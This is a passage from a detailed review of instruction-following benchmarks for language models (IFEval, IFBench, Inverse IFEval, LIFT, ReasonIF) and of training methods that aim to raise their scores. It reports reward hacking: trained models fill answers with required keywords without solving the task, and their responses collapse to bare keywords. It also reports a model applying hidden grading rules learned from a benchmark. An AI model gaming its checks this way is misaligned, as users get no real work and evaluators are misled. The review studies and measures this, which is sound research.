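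Comparing ranks on IFEval and Inverse IFEval also doesn't show whether trained habits cause the failures. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct ranks fifth on IFEval and 15th on Inverse IFEval according to the paper's text (13th according to its chart). Non-thinking models in general rank much lower on Inverse IFEval, so the drop may reflect how much its questions reward reasoning, regardless of the model's habits.

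Some of the published failures look like slips in a difficult task. In the traffic-light example, Claude 4 Opus put four misspellings in a sentence that should have had three, so it had plainly given up correct spelling but miscounted. Asked in another prompt to add the letter b to the end of every word, it turned "unify" into "unifytb". Inverse IFEval classifies that error under counterfactual answering, although the prompt contains no false passage.

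A model asked for deliberately incorrect quiz answers may give correct ones because its developers trained it to be truthful, even though false answers would mislead nobody. This would still be a learned tendency overriding an instruction, but developers want that tendency in most other situations. A refusal or a remark about accuracy in the failed output would point to honesty training, while a plain list of correct answers could also come from a habit of answering correctly. The published failure, from Doubao, is a plain list.

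The wording of that prompt may also contribute to the failures. "Here are 5 questions, but you can only answer 1 correctly" could sound like a remark about the model's ability rather than an instruction. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking scored 58% on the English questions of this type and 95% on the Chinese ones. Such a difference between languages is hard to explain by honesty or a general habit of answering correctly. Wording can't explain all the results, though, because GPT-OSS-120B scored 33% in English and only 14% in Chinese.

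### The comparison with an IQ test

Inverse IFEval includes instructions that few people would need, such as writing a sentence with exactly three typos. Zhang and colleagues don't claim these instructions are useful in themselves, but compare them to IQ test items, which people rarely meet in daily life but which can still measure a general ability. On this view, the benchmark measures how well a model follows instructions unlike those in its training.

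The comparison to an IQ test is reasonable, but it only partly fits the benchmark. People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others. Across the 22 models, English scores on deliberately incorrect answers correlate strongly with scores on textual flaws (about 0.78) but hardly at all with scores on question correction (about 0.03). For example, GPT-OSS-120B is the best model at question correction but among the weaker ones at answering incorrectly on purpose. The eight types therefore don't measure one ability, and the overall score depends on how many questions of each type the benchmark includes.

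Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models could follow these instructions at all. They sampled up to 32 answers per question from each of five models and scored only the best answer to each question. With 32 answers, four of the five models scored close to or above 90%. The researchers conclude that the models are capable of doing well on the benchmark and that suitable training could raise their scores considerably.

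This is a lenient test of ability, because one pass in 32 attempts is enough. A model with only a 7% chance of success per attempt on each question would reach about the same level, since $1 - 0.93^{32} \approx 0.90$. The judge's mistakes also accumulate over the attempts. If it wrongly passed 2% of bad answers at random, a set of 32 bad answers would earn at least one pass nearly half the time. The result does make complete inability unlikely for most of the questions, but a user normally gets only one answer.

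### Later scores

ByteDance, whose researchers helped to create the benchmark, has published scores for newer closed models. *Seed1.8 Model Card* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) reports 80.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 80.3% for ByteDance's Seed1.8. *Seed2.0* reports 80.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, 78.9% for Seed2.0 Pro, 72.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 72.3% for GPT-5.2. The top score has risen by about five points since o3-high. Some of that rise may come from differences in test setup, because GPT-5 at high effort scored 73.7% in English and 76.0% in Chinese in the original study but 78.9% in the Seed1.8 report.

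Training may do more for open-weight models. *Instruction Following Evaluation on IFEval Inverse*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists Qwen3-4B at 44.7% before a form of preference training and 76.1% after it. The higher score would put a very small model ahead of GPT-5.2, listed at 73.7%. The gain is hard to interpret because the listing doesn't describe the training data. A model trained on similar questions could score well without getting better at following other unusual instructions.

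Changing the prompt may help too. In *Structured Outputs in Prompt Engineering*, Ye, Bai and colleagues (2025) report significant gains on Inverse IFEval from giving both the input and the output a fixed structure. If this result holds up, some failures depend on how the prompt presents the instruction.

### Measuring the habit first

*ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing base rate. It takes some of its questions from Inverse IFEval, removes the formatting rules, and records how each model answers without them. A ban on lists counts as a change of format only for a model that used a list in that answer.

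The researchers then wrote 5,000 prompts with three formatting rules each and tested ten models, all with reasoning switched on. A model gets credit for a rule only if it follows it in every prompt for that question that includes the rule. The researchers calculate this rate for single rules, pairs and triples, then average the three. The averages range from 34.0% to 64.7%. Kimi K3, the best model, got credit for 80.2% of single rules but only 50.0% of triples.

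The models rank somewhat differently on ordinary compliance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro satisfied all three rules in a prompt slightly more often than Qwen3.6-27B (66.4% against 65.5%), but Qwen was better at changing its own format (47.8% against 44.8%). However, each model had its own starting format, so they didn't face the same changes. One free answer is also only a rough guide to a model's habit, because sampled answers vary.

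These rates are low partly because the task is strict and the researchers discarded the easiest prompts. Measuring the effect of the habit itself requires comparing rules that oppose it with rules that don't. *Harness-IF* (2026) makes this comparison for coding agents, models that write and run code over many steps. It recorded what agents did when a rule was absent, then labelled the rules that went against those defaults. Across 256 rules, all 12 frontier models tested did worse on the rules that opposed the defaults.

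This is better evidence for the habit explanation than anything in the original benchmark, although rules that oppose a default could also be harder in other ways. It doesn't show where the defaults come from. A model could learn to comment its code as easily from the programs in its pretraining data as from fine-tuning. Researchers could investigate this with Olmo 3, because its training data and the models from each stage are public. They could count how often the code in each stage's training data contains comments, then test after every stage whether the model still follows a ban on comments.

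## New kinds of constraint: from IFEval to IFBench

A rule can be unusual because the model hasn't been trained on that kind of rule, even if it doesn't oppose any habit. Scores on two benchmarks give a rough idea of how much this matters. By 2025, developers were training models on the constraints in IFEval, and IFBench then introduced new ones. Tülu 3 8B, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

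### How IFEval works

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents 25 constraint templates that a short program can check, so that the test needs neither human graders nor a judge model. Many have blanks to fill, such as the number of words or the keyword to include. The templates cover keywords, length, language, letter case, punctuation and formats such as JSON. A few are bans, including one on commas and one on listed words, but none forbids a tag. The closest template requires a title in double angle brackets, which is something like a tag.

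The researchers made each prompt by adding one to three random constraints to a simple request. A language model then removed illogical combinations and reworded the rest, so that a model being tested couldn't do well by recognising one fixed phrase. After the researchers edited the prompts by hand, the final set had 541.

IFEval produces four scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *IFEval*, a guide to running the test, includes a prompt with three constraints: a word count, at least three highlighted sections and no commas. An answer that satisfies two of them gets two out of three at the instruction level but fails at the prompt level.

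Both scores come in a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring runs the program on the answer as written. Loose scoring also tries edited versions and accepts the answer if any of them passes:

$$\text{loose}(r, c) = \max_{t = 1, \dots, 8} \text{strict}(T_t(r), c)$$

Here $r$ is the response, $c$ the constraint and $T_t$ one of eight ways to edit the response. The program tries every combination of three edits (removing markdown asterisks, the first line or the last line), including no edit. This helps when a model adds the required closing sentence but puts it in bold, or starts with a line like "Sure, here it is:".

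Loose scoring works less well for bans. That opening line contains a comma, but the program deletes the line, so an answer that broke a comma ban can still pass. A forbidden `<answer>` tag on the last line of a long answer would be missed in the same way, so a test of a tag ban should use strict scoring.

In 2023, GPT-4's four IFEval scores ranged from 76.9% (prompt-level, strict) to 85.4% (instruction-level, loose). Some publications report only one of the four, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages them, which would give GPT-4 a score of 81.3%. Two published IFEval scores can therefore differ by several points even if the models are equally good.

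The benchmark also lacks base rates for how often answers would satisfy a rule that the prompt didn't state. One sample prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and limits the answer to 487 words. The sample answer has about a dozen words, and almost any answer would have met the limit even if the prompt hadn't stated it. The program doesn't check whether the answer names the right person.

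### From test to training target

Developers can also use a program that scores answers to reward them during training. They can attach the 25 templates to thousands of other requests and train on the results without using any test prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, which describes synthetic training data made by combining requests with IFEval's constraints. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. The open-weight Qwen3.5-27B has the highest score, 95.0%, in LLM Stats' *IFEval*, a table of published scores.

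A score like that could mean the model follows instructions well in general, or only that it has learned 25 kinds of rule. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to find out. They collected constraints that people had tried with language models, wrote others themselves, and kept 58 that a program could check. They added one or two constraints to each of 300 real user requests from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request.

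The scores were much lower than on IFEval, even though the task and the scoring were the same. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints, meaning they learned those particular rules without learning to follow new ones.

### New rules or harder rules?

Many of IFBench's rules would be difficult even for a model trained on them. One allows only words whose length is a prime number. Another requires alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores therefore reflects both how unfamiliar the rules are and how difficult they are.

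Scores for separate groups of rules show that difficulty matters a great deal. The "before" column gives scores for Tülu 3 8B after preference training but before its last training stage, and the "after" column gives scores for the same model after extra training by Pyatkin and colleagues.

| Group of rules | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, letter case | Write only in capitals | 82.9% | 92.0% |
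| IFEval, format | Put a title in double angle brackets | 94.2% | 99.2% |
| IFEval, keywords | Avoid the listed words | 79.3% | 95.4% |
| IFEval, length | Use at most N sentences | 68.6% | 89.3% |
| IFBench, count | Include exactly N numbers | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| IFBench, format | End every sentence with an emoji | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| IFBench, sentence | Make each sentence N words longer than the last | 13.3% | 36.7% |
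| IFBench, words | Use only words of prime length | 7.0% | 48.1% |

All the IFBench groups were supposed to be new to the model, yet its scores before the extra training ranged from 7.0% to 45.3%. Novelty alone can't explain that range. A few IFBench rules are barely new. One sets a minimum and maximum number of words, and another asks the model to choose from a list of options, much as IFEval does. Scores for those individual rules would help show how much novelty matters, but Pyatkin and colleagues report scores only for groups of rules.

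Simple overfitting doesn't explain the results of Tülu's earlier training stages either. Between supervised fine-tuning and the finished model, its IFEval score rose from 72.8% to 82.4% and its IFBench score from 20.7% to 28.9%. The gains are nearly equal in points, so the training after supervised fine-tuning taught the model something it could use on new rules. But that training removed 35% of the failures on IFEval and only 10% of those on IFBench.

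A fair comparison would test the same constraints on models that had and hadn't been trained on them. Researchers could split a pool of constraints at random into sets 1 and 2, train one copy of a model on each set, and test both copies on both sets. The numbers below are made up.

| | Score on set 1 | Score on set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on set 1 | 90% | 50% |
| Copy trained on set 2 | 70% | 80% |

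Looking only at the first copy, you would see a gap of 40 points between familiar and new rules. But set 2 is harder. Comparing scores within each column removes that difference:

$$\text{cost of novelty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(90 - 70) + (80 - 50)\right] = 25 \text{ points}$$

Pyatkin and colleagues ran two experiments that come close to this. In one, the number-range experiment described earlier, unfamiliar numbers lowered the scores. Training on a wider range that included the tested one often worked better than training on the tested range alone, so variety seems to help.

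They also left one category of IFEval rules at a time out of training. Leaving out the length or keyword rules lowered the overall IFEval score the most. Leaving out the letter case or format rules barely changed it, and it stayed at about 89.7%. This could mean that practice on other rules carries over. But the model already followed 94.2% of the format rules before this training, so training on them could add little. The overall score also hides changes within a category. If the missing category made up an eighth of the test, a 16-point drop there would lower the total by only 2 points.

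### Training on 29 more constraints

For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraints, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25. They took requests from Tülu's fine-tuning data, attached several constraints to each, and used a list of known conflicts to avoid impossible combinations. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a program gave each answer the reward

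$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the result of the check on constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ set how much that constraint counts. If a prompt has three constraints that each count for 1, an answer that satisfies two of them earns 2. The model can therefore learn from a hard prompt even if none of its answers satisfies every rule. The rewards then feed into GRPO, the algorithm described earlier. The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer does what the user asked.

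This training raised Tülu's score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. (The paper's introduction gives a final IFBench score of 45.9% and compares it with the finished Tülu 3, although the training started from the earlier version.) Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than stopping at three, even though the test prompts contain at most three.

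Some of the training rules in IFTrain closely resemble the test rules in IFBench, so the rise on IFBench is weaker evidence than it seems that models can learn to follow new rules. Both sets include a rule, worded almost identically, that the model must put a keyword at a given word position in a given sentence. An IFTrain rule requires one palindrome, and an IFBench rule requires at least ten. Another IFTrain rule requires the model to copy the text between two character positions, and IFBench has the same rule with word positions.

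These similarities probably account for some of the improvement. The "words" group, which contains the near-identical keyword rule, improved the most, by 41 points. But similarity can't account for everything, because the "count" group also contains a near copy of a training rule and improved by only 8 points. Scores for each rule, sorted by how closely it resembles a training rule, would show how well the training generalizes to less similar rules.

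A comparison of training methods suggests that reinforcement learning's large advantage on familiar kinds of rule mostly doesn't carry over to new ones. The researchers trained the same Tülu model with DPO, a form of preference training, and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and checks for both. On IFEval, which tests the familiar kinds, GRPO reached 89.7% and DPO reached 79.7%. On IFBench, which tests new ones, GRPO scored 30.6% and DPO scored 29.3%, a difference of about four prompts out of 300.

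After constraint training, base models scored higher on IFBench than models that had already been instruction-tuned. A Llama 3.1 base model scored 54.1%, compared with 44.6% for Tülu, which is built on the same base. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning, because the base models wrote a reasoning trace before answering. But the base models also had a length limit five times as high, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning or of the starting model.

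The prompt template for these base models included an instruction to use `<answer>` tags, as DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero did, so a ban on the tag would conflict with the template.

The timing of the rule can matter too. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9% on IFBench when the rule came with the request, and 71.7% when the prompt supplied an existing answer and asked the model to rewrite it to fit a rule. This resembles the comma experiments, in which models produced fuller answers by writing first and editing afterwards. But the version trained from the Qwen base model scored lower on rewriting (50.0%) than when the rule came with the request (55.8%).

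### Following the rule and forgetting the task

The constraint training made Tülu's ordinary answers worse. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to compare answers with those of a reference model, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. Scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by only 1 to 2 points, so the model hadn't lost much ability.

In one example, a trained model had to work out how much a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. Its response also had to include at least 972 words, several keywords, at least five uses of "interview" and at least six highlighted sections. The model repeatedly printed the keywords in bold and never solved the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns the reward without doing the work the reward was meant to encourage.

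To see how general the problem was, Pyatkin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rate answers against the original requests with the constraints removed. On both benchmarks, it rated the answers from before the training higher. You would partly expect this from any model that obeys strange rules, because a summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet looks bad to a judge that hasn't been shown the rule.

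The researchers then added a second model to the reward, which scored the general quality of each answer. If $V$ is the reward from the constraint checks and $S$ is the quality score, the final reward was

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

If a prompt has one constraint, worth 1 point, a good answer that follows it scores 2 and a poor answer that follows it scores 0.5. An answer that breaks the constraint scores 0, however good it is.

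The mixed reward brought AlpacaEval back up to 31.6%, but IFBench reached only 30%, compared with 44.6% under the original reward, so most of the improvement on new rules disappeared. Many of the extra passes may have come from answers that neglected the task, which IFBench doesn't check. The mixed-reward run also used different settings, including half as many answers per prompt, so the lower score may have other causes.

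### Rewarding the content as well

Two later projects tried to include the task in the reward. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used programs to check constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge constraints on style and content. An answer earns half the reward if it satisfies every constraint the programs check, and the other half if it satisfies every constraint the model judges.

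Their 22,000 training prompts average 6.2 constraints each. The researchers started with existing answers, asked a model what constraints each answer already satisfied, and added those to the request. This makes impossible combinations unlikely, because at least one answer is known to fit. They took length limits from the existing answers too.

The method, called VerIF, raised the IFEval score of Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuned version from 68.4% to 84.5%. It also helped with multilingual conversations and with instructions in system messages, neither of which appeared in the training data. Both kinds of check mattered. With only the programs, the IFEval score reached 74.7%, and the score on CFBench, a test with many kinds of constraint, fell from 63% to 59%. These lower scores are unsurprising, because this version ignored the constraints that needed a judge, which were about 78% of those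 in training.

With VerIF, Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, which tests general answers, rose from 7.9% to 22.0%, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues' training made general answers worse. But Peng and colleagues started from a version of Tülu that had not yet had preference training, so its score had much less room to fall. The finished Tülu 3 scored 39.9% in their tests. They also didn't test VerIF on the 58 new constraints. The IFBench in their paper is an unrelated benchmark for judge models.

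*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. Its benchmark, LIFT-Bench, has 784 tasks in which a model writes a document about a topic. Most tasks include an outline and apply each constraint to one section, such as requiring the history section to be in German. Programs check some constraints, and a judge model checks others, such as whether a section discusses a required subject. LIFT-Train, a companion set of training tasks, uses the same scoring as its reward.

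They trained Qwen2.5-7B on either IFTrain or LIFT-Train and tested it on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

Each kind of training helped mainly on the benchmark with the same kind of constraints. IFTrain added 16 points on IFBench and 3 on LIFT-Bench, while LIFT-Train added 40 points on LIFT-Bench and 1 on IFBench. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench were new to both models, and neither training set changed the scores on them by as much as 2 points. Goldstein and colleagues present those small changes as an advantage for LIFT-Train, but without error bars they could be noise. It is safer to conclude that neither kind of training did much to improve instruction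 following in general, at least in this small model.

The IFTrain run showed the same reward hacking that Pyatkin and colleagues saw. As the reward reached its maximum, the median answer on separate validation prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. Some outputs contained only the required keywords. LIFT-Train caused no such collapse, even in a version that had no outlines and whose prompts looked more like IFTrain's. This supports the idea that rewarding the content prevents the problem.

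The judge is rather lenient. In a sample of 305 answers checked by people, it accepted 45 of the 78 that people rejected. The same scoring also set the reward for LIFT-Train, so part of the 40-point gain may come from learning what this judge accepts.

### Open and closed models in 2026

IFBench scores rose quickly after 2025. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard from an independent testing firm, ranks the closed model Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. MiniMax-M3's predecessor, M2.7, scored 76%, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026).

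MiniMax-M3 is an open-weight model, although its weights were not yet available when Artificial Analysis published its first results on 8 June 2026. The Chinese company MiniMax has since posted them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under its own community licence. The model has about 428 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active at a time, so only people with a lot of hardware can run it.

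MiniMax-M3 and Grok 4.3 differ by 0.4 percentage points, or about one prompt in 300. On a test of this size, a score of 83% has a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way, so the leaderboard can't show which model is better.

Open-weight models have the two best overall scores on LIFT-Bench. The table shows some of the 17 models tested, and a perfect score is 1. The overall score gives equal weight to tasks with rules for separate sections and tasks with rules for the whole answer.

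| Model | Weights | Rules for sections | Rules for the whole answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
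| Qwen3-32B | Open | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

GPT-5.5's lead over the two leading open models comes from rules that apply to the whole answer. The three are about level on rules for separate sections. Nearly every model did worse on whole-answer rules, even when Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten rules or fewer, so the number of rules doesn't explain the drop.

Clashes between rules may explain some of it. The software that generates the tasks doesn't check all the rules in a task against one another. In the paper's example, a section must be in German and contain the English word "tournament" at least three times. A model that sensibly used the German word "Turnier" instead would fail. Oddly, GPT-5 nano ties with GPT-5.5 on rules for the whole answer, though it does far worse on section rules (0.59 against 0.96). The whole-answer half of the benchmark may depend as much on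 how a model handles awkward combinations of rules as on how well it follows rules.

These results show little sign of a general gap between open and closed models on tests of this kind. But the open models near the top are very large, and the smaller ones that many people can run on their own hardware score much lower.

### What a public test still measures

In June 2026, about a year after IFBench was released, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its combined index because of "saturation", meaning its scores no longer separated the leading models.

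Benchmarks can saturate without cheating. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studied many benchmarks and found more saturation in older ones and less in those with larger test sets. Keeping the test data private made no consistent difference once the researchers accounted for age. IFBench has only 300 prompts, so its scores would stop separating good models fairly soon even if no developer targeted it.

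But high scores on a public test are also harder to interpret. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two ways a test can lose its value: developers may train on material that resembles the test ("benchmaxxing"), or the test items themselves may end up in the training data ("benchleaking"). The paper looked at other benchmarks, so it provides no evidence that either has happened with IFBench.

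Leaked prompts would probably harm IFBench less than they would a quiz, because IFBench has no answer key to memorise. The 58 rules and the programs that check them are more useful than the prompts to a developer, who can attach the rules to new requests and train on them, as developers did with IFEval's 25 rules. A model trained this way could score 83% without getting better at following rules outside the benchmark. Few developers publish enough about their training data for outsiders to tell whether this happened.

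Small changes to a familiar test can reveal the difference. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results on 89 programming tasks before and after such changes, including new requirements. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones. The paper also describes Schaeffer and Räuker's audit of Kimi K3.1, in which the model's output included hidden grading rules that weren't in its instructions. When the auditors edited a task to contradict one of those rules, the model kept applying the old rule.

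A similar test for IFBench would take little work. Researchers could replace "words of prime length" with "words whose length is a multiple of three", or ask for an emoji at the start of every sentence instead of the end. They would need to check that the new rules are no harder by testing them on a model trained on neither version. If a model that scores 83% on the public rules does about as well on the altered ones, its skill extends at least to these variations. A sharp drop in its score would mean that it has mostly learned the 58 rules.

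## Rules for the reasoning trace

The rules in IFEval and IFBench apply to a model's answer. A user may also want to control the reasoning trace, for example by asking for it in French or in a format that a program can read. Open-weight models break rules about the trace far more often than the same rules about the answer.

### Why the trace keeps its usual form

Special markers show where the trace begins and ends. DeepSeek's models write the trace between opening and closing "think" markers, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models put it in a channel labelled "analysis". Everything after the trace counts as the answer.

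Training usually rewards only the answer, but under GRPO the resulting advantage applies to every token of the output, including the trace. A correct answer earns the same reward whether its trace is in ordinary sentences or in capitals, but the model almost never writes a trace in capitals, so training strengthens the ordinary kind. DeepSeek's format reward for R1-Zero covered the markers around the trace but not the style of the text between them. Developers also have a practical reason to leave the trace alone. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* that good reasoning can take many valid forms, which makes it hard to specify.

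The habits that result seem similar across models. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the steps connect in 1,260 traces and found similar structures in reasoning models built on different base models. The similarity could reflect shared habits, but hard problems might also require the same backtracking and checking whoever solves them.

### The same rule in two places

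*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 300 items, each pairing a mathematics or science question with one rule for the reasoning trace. The questions range from school problems to competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

| Rule | Items | What the reasoning must do |
|---|---|---|
| No commas | 56 | Contain no comma |
| Word limit | 53 | Stay under a set number of words |
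| Language | 52 | Use only the named language |
| Disclaimer | 49 | End with an exact phrase, such as "THIS ANALYSIS WAS CREATED BY AI" |
| JSON | 47 | Be wrapped in JSON |
| Capitals | 43 | Be in English and entirely in capitals |

They tested six open-weight models, ranging from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 itself. Each model got the same questions and rules in two runs. In the first, the rule applied to the reasoning trace. In the second, the prompt told the model to reason in the main response, between two tags, and to follow the rule there.

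On average, the models followed the rule 15.6% of the time in the trace and 57.3% in the response. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking did best in both, with 25.0% and 78.7%. No model produced a trace in JSON or in capitals, although GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON rule 75% of the time in its response. The language rule was the easiest to follow in the trace, and DeepSeek-R1 followed it every time.

Some of the gap may come from length. A single lower-case letter breaks the capitals rule, and a trace is often much longer than a written-out explanation. If a model had an independent 99.9% chance of getting each word right, it would pass in 82% of 200-word texts but only 14% of 2,000-word texts. But length can't be the main reason for the zeros, because models often ignore the rule from the start. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to add 10 and 5 with fewer than five words of reasoning. Its trace began "Hmm,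 the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words." The model had understood the rule, but the sentence restating it was already over the limit.

The models might also fail because the word "reasoning" doesn't make clear which text the rule covers. Kwon and colleagues tested this on three models by adding a sentence that named the markers and told the model to reason only between them, but compliance barely changed.

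### Passing without obeying

To choose the word limit, Kwon and colleagues ran the questions without any rule and counted the words in each trace. They set the limit at the 20th percentile for each source of questions, so a model that ignored it would still pass about 20% of the time. A fixed limit, such as 300 words, would have favoured models that happen to write short traces.

The main text describes a separate limit for each model, but according to the appendix, the benchmark uses the lengths from GPT-OSS-120B, which typically wrote the shortest traces. The 20% therefore applies only to that model, and a model with longer traces would pass less often by chance. Yakovleva and colleagues ran the benchmark on Qwen3-32B, which never met the limit.

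The language rule has a base rate too, although the researchers don't discuss it. Of its 52 items, 14 require English, so a model that always reasoned in English would score 27%. All six models scored above 27%, but a score near that level is not evidence that a model followed the rule. An open-weight Nemotron model from Nvidia scored exactly 27% in Yakovleva and colleagues' tests.

Kwon and colleagues also report that models follow trace rules less often on harder problems. For each of the six models, they correlated trace compliance with the share of correct answers across the five sources of questions. The correlations averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.39 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.99 for GPT-OSS-20B. Because each correlation rests on only five points, it has to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and only two of the six do. Adjusting for trace length cut the correlation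 for Qwen3-235B from 0.86 to 0.34 and left GPT-OSS-20B's unchanged. All six correlations are positive, so the link is plausible, but there are too few data points to show how strong it is.

### Training a model to control its trace

Kwon and colleagues first tried feedback, telling the model when its trace had broken the rule and asking the question again. This raised compliance by 16.6 points on average, but every model stayed below 45%. The gain was largest for the word limit, partly because models tend to reason less on a second attempt. Some of the overall gain would have occurred without feedback, because the researchers kept every trace that complied and retried only the failures.

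They then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on its own traces, rewritten to follow the rules. A program made the simple changes, and GPT-4o did the translation and shortening. Training on 238 examples raised trace compliance from 11% to 27%, while answer accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Compliance with the capitals rule rose from 0% to 35%, so the model could write such traces. Training on another 715 examples raised overall compliance to 44%, but answer accuracy fell to 68%.

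Yakovleva and colleagues got much further with Qwen3-32B by correcting less. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes a trace, and an editor (a program or GPT-5) finds the first place where it breaks the rule.
2. The editor replaces only the text needed to fix that place, and the model continues from there.
3. The process repeats, up to ten times, until the trace follows the rule.
4. Training raises the probability of the corrected tokens alone.

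The corrections averaged fewer than two tokens each. For instance, if the rule requires Chinese and the model begins in English, the editor supplies a Chinese opening. After a few such corrections, the model continues in Chinese on its own.

The table shows compliance on ReasonIF before training, after GRPO with a reward for following the rule, and after two versions of the editing method. The "fixed" version uses corrections to the original model's traces, and the "renewed" version keeps collecting corrections as the model learns.

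| Rule | Before | GRPO | Fixed edits | Renewed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0% | 38% | 70% | 96% |
| JSON | 0% | 0% | 75% | 95% |
| Language | 44% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Word limit | 0% | 65% | 99.9% | 99% |
| No commas | 26% | 97% | 94% | 99% |
| Disclaimer | 7% | 77% | 79% | 94% |
| Overall | 13% | 64% | 87% | 97% |

The GRPO column shows how a habit can survive even when training rewards the form of the trace. If the model never writes a trace in JSON, every trace in a group gets the same reward of zero, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The result for capitals varied widely between training runs (standard deviation of 29 points), which suggests it depended on whether the model happened to produce a few successes to learn from.

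Training on only the corrected tokens also helped. Compliance reached 87%, compared with 40% when the researchers trained on every token in the same edited traces. Nearly all of those tokens were ones the model would have written anyway.

These figures are all for rules the model had practised. The researchers also tested three new rules, which required the model to put a draft answer between `<answer_draft>` tags, use four labelled sections, or compare two approaches under set headings. The original model followed these rules 2% of the time on average, and the tag rule 1% of the time. The fixed edits raised the average to 68%, but the renewed edits, which had done better on the practised rules, raised it to only 34%. As with IFTrain and IFBench, high scores on practised rules did not reliably predict high scores on new ones. On 400 olympiad-level maths problems, accuracy fell slightly, from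 61% to 57% with fixed edits and 59% with renewed ones. Imitating complete GPT-5 responses lowered it to 43%.

Training a model to follow instructions in its trace can make it worse at following them in its answer. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the traces and answers of six models against the rules in IFEval. Qwen3-14B satisfied 38% of them in its traces and 90% in its answers. They then trained it on traces rewritten to follow other kinds of instruction, such as reasoning in the voice of Albert Einstein. The version with the best traces satisfied 68% of the rules there, but only 54% in its answers. Using one set of add-on weights for the trace and another for the answer gave 68% and 87%, so the two skills are compatible.

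### When the rule is not to reason at all

A user can also ask a model to skip the reasoning and give only the answer. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. With the built-in trace switched off, the models moved their reasoning into the visible response. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, still wrote out at least one step of inference in 99.9% of its open-ended responses with the trace off.

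A strict instruction to give only the answer helped, but not reliably. On open-ended questions, it raised the share of responses containing only an answer from near zero to about 40%, averaged over five models, but accuracy fell by about 15 points. The researchers describe the continued reasoning as inertia, but the drop in accuracy shows that the extra text was often useful. Models may keep reasoning out of habit, or they may be prioritizing a correct answer over the rule. Yes-or-no questions, which require less written work, produced the least reasoning.

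### Does reasoning help with rules about the answer?

Reasoning seemed to help in the Taboo games and, overall, on Inverse IFEval. But in *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning usually lowered compliance on IFEval and on ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions with rules that depend on one another. On ComplexBench, a model that breaks one rule also fails any that depend on it.

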